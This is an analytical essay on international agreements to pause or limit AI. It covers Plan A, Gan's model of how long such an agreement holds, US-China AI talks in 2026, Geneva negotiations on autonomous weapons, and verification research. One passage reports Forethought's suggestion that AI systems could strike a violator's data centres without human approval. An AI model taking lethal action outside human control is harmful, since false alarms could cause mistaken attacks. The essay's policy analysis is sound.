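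Schelling's case is much stronger for a war than for peacetime. A leader at peace would take a huge risk for a ten-day advantage, but one who was losing a major war might think the risk worthwhile. Schell had no way to prevent this. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, he accepts that if Russia broke the agreement, the United States could respond only by returning to nuclear arms.

### Plan A

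The most detailed proposal for an AI pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI advance under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040 while researchers work on making it safe. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Companies can train models only in audited clusters. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short unsigned summary, puts the share of chips tracked at 98.5 per cent.

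Most of the progress before 2035 comes from adding chips, because the agreement is designed to hold back better software. Companies can still study new algorithms but have to publish them, and a joint body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

Plan A would enforce the agreement through what Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

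A country might still try a secret project. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that one would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader objected that China would benefit just from slowing America down, so it could sign the agreement, run a secret project and gain even if the project failed. This objection leaves out what China would lose if the United States found the project. But the reader is right that the estimate isn't enough to show that a secret project wouldn't be worth trying, because the remaining probability includes projects that stay hidden but advance too slowly to win, and those would leave the countries running them little worse off.

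Ordinary phones and computers are less of a worry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that a country would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, and nobody could do that in secret.

### Dry tinder

Forethought, a research group, is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but thinks it could make a collapse of the agreement much more dangerous. Plan A holds software back while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Its concern is that a collapse could then set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster.

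The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A country that thought its rival might start one would be tempted to go first, as in Schelling's race to rearm, but this race would be much faster.

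These figures depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. If ten times the compute made research only about three times faster, as in the model discussed below, a 10,000-fold increase would speed up the explosion 100-fold, and it would take almost four days in 2040. That would still hardly give governments time to respond. The estimate also assumes that AI can improve its own software this way. Forethought says Plan A could cause an intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented.

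At the rates Forethought quotes from Plan A, compute would grow about 1,000-fold by the start of 2035 and only another tenfold during the pause, so most of the danger would already be in place when the pause began. Small gaps in tracking would also become more serious as compute grew. If 1.5 per cent of the world's compute stayed untracked, by 2040 the untracked part would equal 15 per cent of all the compute that existed when the pause began.

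Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. By the same logic, China would not destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. But the attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then these would make up most of the economy. A president who hadn't negotiated the agreement might well refuse to order such an attack, or take several days to decide.

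### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The gap between them stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with, so it needs less time to catch up. That catch-up time is also how long the leader has to respond.

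In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so four times as much only doubles the speed of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas it picks up from the leader. If its own research speed is *a*, the gap is *G* and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, it catches a leader that has stopped after

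*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. This simple version ignores any growth in *a* during the catch-up itself, which Gan's full calculation includes. Diffusion shrinks as the gap does, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. That is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, which happens to be the breakout time that the 2015 Iran deal aimed for. During the pause *a* keeps rising, and *T* falls.

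Gan then asks whether the countries would keep to the agreement. He gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and its rival, still waiting, gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. When the chance of this is *q*, cheating doesn't pay if

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5

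which requires *q* to be at least 32 per cent.

Monitoring detects a cheater at random times, at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance of detection within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. For that chance to reach 32 per cent, *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Both countries must also be willing to accept monitoring. It reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.0556. At that limit, the shortest workable window is 6.89 months.

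| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

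Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. Halving it keeps cooperation going until at least month 31.8. The model stops there because, from then on, a cheater could not catch up before Gan's 36-month pause is due to end.

### How much do the dates mean?

The calibration is illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says the values he assigns to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and he also chose the monitoring cost. The shrinking window is more robust because it follows from growing compute and a fixed gap, whatever the payoffs.

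Other reasonable inputs give very different dates. Gan's main example assumes a race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the figure is 80 per cent in the scenario he took his other numbers from. At 80 per cent, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its programme in response to cheating, which removes the threat that holds the agreement together. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable and cooperation lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This supports Forethought's doubt about whether governments would act, even when they would only have to restart their own programme.

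The standard for deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated despite the minimum level of monitoring would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Gan may make the agreement look more fragile than it is by treating a follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

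### Closer rivals have less time

The follower in Gan's example is much weaker than China. It does research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which by his square-root rule requires 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, which by the same rule gives it 38 per cent of the speed. Gan also reports results for followers at 27 and 42 per cent of the leader's speed, and cooperation lasts until month 8.0 with the slower one and month 2.5 with the faster. If everything else in his example fitted the two countries, their agreement would break down within eight months.

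Plan A would further narrow the gap between the United States and China. It makes algorithms public, and Forethought notes that China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these gains would attract China to the agreement but make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a version that preserved the American lead as containment.

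However, Plan A's compute grows much more slowly during the pause than Gan assumes. It doubles about every 18 months at the middle of the range Forethought quotes, compared with every six months in Gan's model. In Gan's formula for two equal countries, cheating benefits a country only if it produces a decisive lead. If a decisive lead is the progress that a full-speed programme could make in 12 months at the start of the pause, cooperation lasts 12.4 months at Gan's growth rate and about 31 months at Plan A's, which is still only about half of the planned five years.

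### Better algorithms

A secret project can also catch up by using better algorithms on the same chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, well above the threefold rate that Parshall used. If progress multiplies efficiency by *g* each year, a project with 1/*C* of the compute it needs today will have enough after

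ln *C* / ln *g*

years. For a hidden project with a tenth of the compute (*C* = 10) and sixfold progress, this is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. With a hundredth of the compute it would take about 31 months.

During a pause, the hidden project, which starts 15 months behind the frontier, catches up in 15 months because the frontier doesn't move. If everyone else had carried on, it would still be 15 months behind.

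The calculation also assumes that the hidden project benefits from all the progress. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which would make sharing easy, but a small project might not be able to use everything. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a project with few chips would catch up much more slowly.

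Another commenter wanted to stop researchers from spreading any new ideas, with American and Chinese officials watching each other's laboratories. A third asked what would happen if those laboratories then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but the two governments most able to break the agreement would both know it, and each could use it in secret.

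### Ways to make a pause last longer

Gan's model makes it possible to compare several remedies and risks on the same scale.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation lasts until |
| --- | --- |
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Response takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |

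A limit on chips that stopped compute from growing would also stop the follower's catch-up time from falling. Forethought leans towards an agreement of this kind, which would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. Its best argument is that governments could easily change their minds later, because adding chips to a small stock is much easier than persuading anyone to destroy a large one.

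Forethought admits that software progress leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. It also thinks AI is probably safer when developers improve it by adding compute, because a very large model can reason in text that people can check, while a smaller model might need to reason in a form that nobody can read. A chip limit would therefore make the pause more stable but could make the AI harder to control, and Forethought isn't sure which matters more.

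Responding faster also helps, since each month of delay in the table shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a violation and keep a programme ready to restart. But if an intelligence explosion took only days, no government would decide in time. Forethought suggests programming AI systems to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the agreement, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable but also make false alarms extremely dangerous. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would mean about a 17 per cent chance of a mistaken attack during a five-year pause.

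Shared safety research looks like the cheapest way to improve an agreement. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes less risky and more valuable to both, so both are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring. Gan estimates that matched research would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In his example, this extends cooperation by more than six months, and it still helps if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent. But the model leaves out the possibility that safety research also reveals how to build more capable AI.

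### Rules for leaving

An agreement also needs rules for how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that none of the major arms control and environmental treaties he examined specified when its goal would be met and the whole treaty could end. Most only have rules for a country that wants to leave early. He recommends setting the limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out what would make it safe to relax them, and letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

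Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members that had to wait longer to withdraw could fall behind. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. It is also shorter than the catch-up times in Gan's main example, but a country that intends to cheat won't give notice.

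Finke warns that if a pause has a fixed end date, companies could spend the last months preparing to race. But a cheater gains less when the leader is about to restart anyway, which is why the threat fades near the end of Gan's 36-month pause. This protection disappears if the leader renews the pause without finding the cheater's secret project, because the cheater keeps all its progress. Each renewal should therefore follow a thorough new round of inspections.

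If the agreement has to end early, the countries could restart together. Schelling suggested something like this for a disarmed world on the edge of war, in which the rivals would agree to rebuild small arsenals at the same time, under the inspections that had verified their disarmament, so that neither had to fear finishing second. He said only that it "just might" work. An AI version would be somewhat easier to arrange in advance, since the inspectors would already be in the data centres and could confirm that both sides had started on the same day. But it would not protect against a country that had started earlier somewhere else.

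## What have governments been willing to negotiate on AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit any chip, model or weapon, or to admit inspectors, which left them far short of a pause like Plan A. Hedging helps explain why, because a government that wants to keep its options open judges a proposal partly by which options it would close.

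### What a leader and a laggard can accept

Suppose China is three months behind the United States and both agree to stop improving their models. If inspectors can enforce the freeze, China stays three months behind throughout. If they can't, and only the United States complies, China catches up after three months and is nine months ahead after a year. A country that is behind should therefore resist an enforceable freeze, as the Soviet Union did in 1964, but it might welcome one it could evade.

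The country that leads in AI has more reason than its rival to want a freeze enforced, but it also has more to lose from inspections, because its unreleased models are most worth stealing. Unless it fears the technology itself, it will probably prefer no limits. Both countries can easily accept talks, hotlines and promises about how they will use AI, since these don't require either to give up any chips or models.

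In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

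China's position is harder to test. Xi Jinping told Trump in September that the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other (Xinhua, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026), which sounds like a complaint about export controls. China's foreign ministry also said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Neither position shows how Beijing would respond to a freeze with inspectors, which Washington has not publicly offered.

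### The September agreement

American officials proposed the AI dialogue in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks therefore began between officials who mostly negotiate over tariffs.

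Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. The American terms below come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which the political scientist Erica Lonergan quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The Chinese terms come from *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

| | American text | Chinese text |
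| --- | --- | --- |
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next round** | By November 2026 | In November |
| **Incidents** | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The terms match closely, but the governments disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), and Xinhua kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

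Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary and non-binding, and are meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The dialogue and the channel would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between the two countries, and neither includes verification or enforcement.

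That also makes them easier to agree on, because nobody has to count chips before using a hotline. But the two governments have left a lot undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By comparison, a 1971 US-Soviet agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war.

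### What could an alert achieve?

An alert can be useful even if the other side can't verify it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system from one country starts attacking power stations in another, and the victim puts the chance of an accident at 30 per cent. The first country's government would send an alert after 90 per cent of accidents, and after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, to disguise them. An alert should then raise the victim's estimate to 56 per cent, which might be enough to delay retaliation.

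If no alert comes, the estimate should fall to about 6 per cent. Once a channel exists, a government that hesitates to admit an accident will look guilty. It may well hesitate, because an honest alert could reveal a model its rival didn't know about, or show how poorly a company guards its systems. Clear rules on what to report would help, since a government could then send an alert without seeming to confess to anything unusual.

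### Did the November round take place?

It isn't clear whether the dialogue met separately in November. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance it. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's later comments to CNBC mentioned a round of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

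After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), is much vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and always keep AI under human control. His statement is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention military decisions. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, which might eventually cover AI.

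Bessent may have accurately described a private understanding, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such a promise would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Promises about human control

The November understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2024 statement covers a single decision that neither government appeared to want to hand to a machine. Bessent's version would cover every major military operation, so if both sides meant it, it would constrain far more of what armed forces might want to do with AI.

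However, "major" and "involved" can both be interpreted loosely. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in two minutes is involved, even if he has read almost none of it. A government could technically keep its promise while letting the software make nearly all the decisions.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect a violation. The theory that favours limits on behaviour works best when other states can see it, as they can when a missile test leaves debris in orbit. They can usually see that a country has launched an attack, but not whether a person or a program decided on it. The promise requires no inspections only because neither side has asked for a way to check it.

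The promise may still have some value. Military planners in both countries could cite it when arguing against a system that acts alone, and a government that publicly broke it would lose credibility. Both effects are modest and depend on Chinese officials accepting that Xi made the promise.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also held talks at the United Nations in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. At its review conference in November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year.

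Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the week.

| When | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify existing law and add new rules "where appropriate" |
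| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the weakest version, which leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Any member can still block it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

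Løvold wants a treaty, and the final bargaining took place behind closed doors, so his account of who said what deserves some caution. He blames both Russia and the United States, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). He says both weakened the earlier drafts, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the last hours. The United States may therefore not have had to decide whether to block the 2 a.m. text on its own.

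Requiring consensus makes such an outcome likely even without determined opponents. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28 per cent.

Russia and the United States took similar positions although Russia is far behind in AI and the United States leads, so a country's standing in AI doesn't explain much here. Both have large armed forces that might want autonomous weapons, and both kept that option. Russia's delegation may also have lacked the authority to agree to negotiations, since its head reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates told Løvold that this was a tactic.

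### Behaviour and possession

So far, governments have accepted either limits on how they use AI or no limits. They have not adopted proposals to limit what they own.

| Measure | What it limits | Could a rival detect a violation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 nuclear statement | Behaviour: letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Very unlikely |
| November 2026 understanding, in Bessent's version | Behaviour: launching major operations without a person involved | Rarely |
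| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Nothing | There is no limit to violate |
| Geneva decision of November 2026 | Nothing yet | There is no limit to violate |
| Ban on using autonomous weapons | Behaviour | Sometimes, from captured weapons or a pattern of attacks |
| Ban on owning autonomous weapons | Possession | Only by inspecting software |
| Cap on AI chips | Possession | Partly, with inspectors |

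The protocol that most countries wanted in Geneva could have fit either of the two rows on autonomous weapons. The convention's full title refers to restrictions on the use of weapons, which suggests that the protocol would have limited behaviour. A ban on possession would be much harder to enforce, because a drone that requires a human decision one day can be updated to work without one the next.

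### The case against AI arms control

Some critics think even successful negotiations would be a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China wants an agreement for two reasons. They expect China to cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. China is also behind in leading models and the chips that run them, so anything that slows everyone else down helps it.

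The two reasons depend on each other. A freeze would keep China behind if it complied as fully as the United States, so Beijing would have little reason to want one. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong against an agreement without verification, but much weaker against one inspectors could enforce.

They think effective verification is almost impossible. Arms control usually works by counting and capping weapons, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also say that companies' proprietary models would make verification harder, and that a cheater can use an agreement to learn about its rival's systems.

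They support this with historical cases. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties knew but did little. The Soviet Union broke several agreements, and its Biopreparat program is an example of what they fear. The INF Treaty is a more mixed case. Its inspectors did their job, but inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

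Dodge and Hochberg also cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, and Dodge and Hochberg warn that international AI governance could spread dangerous capabilities in the same way. Their warning is a good reason to be careful about joint research, but an agreement to count chips need not involve sharing any technology.

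They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud access and skilled people, while advancing as fast as possible themselves. They admit that current controls leak. They cite Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations looking for restricted chips through cloud services.

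This is hard to reconcile with their view that computing power is not suited to inspections or ceilings. To enforce export controls, American officials have to know where the chips go, which is also most of what they would need to verify a cap. But partial success is more useful for export controls than for a cap. Export controls that stop half the chips still leave China with fewer chips. An agreement that let China keep half its chips in secret, while the United States declared all of its own, could leave the United States worse off than no agreement.

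Denial may not work for long, either. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American control over the key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If it is five, a quarter of today's leverage would remain after ten years. They see this as a reason to tighten controls now. Someone who favours an agreement could equally argue that the United States should negotiate while it still has something to trade.

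### Should governments develop verification first?

Supporters of verification research want to build the tools before anyone has agreed to use them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, calls this aim "radical optionality". The tools would be a latent capability for arms control, since governments would not have to sign anything now but could move quickly if they changed their minds.

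According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools that would check narrow claims without exposing the models themselves. A company might use them to prove, for example, that certain chips were only running finished models and not training new ones, or that the model it was using internally was the one that had passed agreed safety tests.

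Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs samples of declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes what it finds, including the failures. Both projects are tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips, and Amodo stands to gain if governments want its products.

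The best argument for starting the engineering work early is that governments may be willing to negotiate only briefly. If a frightening incident made both governments willing to negotiate for 18 months, engineers who only then began the five years of work that Harack and colleagues expected would finish three and a half years too late. If earlier research had left only a year of work, they could finish in time.

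Nuclear testing offers a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped settle a long argument over measurement. But it happened only because political relations had already improved, so it doesn't show that good verification tools make governments willing to use them.

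In *Position*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to help lead research on arms control, but they accept that the time for AI arms control "may not be now". They favour confidence-building measures in the meantime. They also note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while nobody has a comparable way to predict whether an AI system will do harm. Amodo's approach partly avoids this problem, because it is easier to show which program a chip ran than to show that the program is safe.

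Dodge and Hochberg could reply that checking declared chips does nothing about secret ones, and that impressive verification tools might persuade American leaders to trust an agreement they shouldn't. They could argue more strongly from the Treaty of Versailles, because the other parties knew Germany was cheating and better detection would not have helped. Supporters of verification research have no technical answer to this, because a government has to decide whether to punish a violation.

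However, Dodge and Hochberg's objections to a treaty are not good objections to the research. The research doesn't oblige the United States to slow down or admit inspectors, and the same tools might help to trace smuggled chips. If the test sites show that a determined state can always cheat, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence. If the tools work, a freeze would preserve the American lead, which removes one of Dodge and Hochberg's main objections but gives Beijing a reason to refuse. China would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips.
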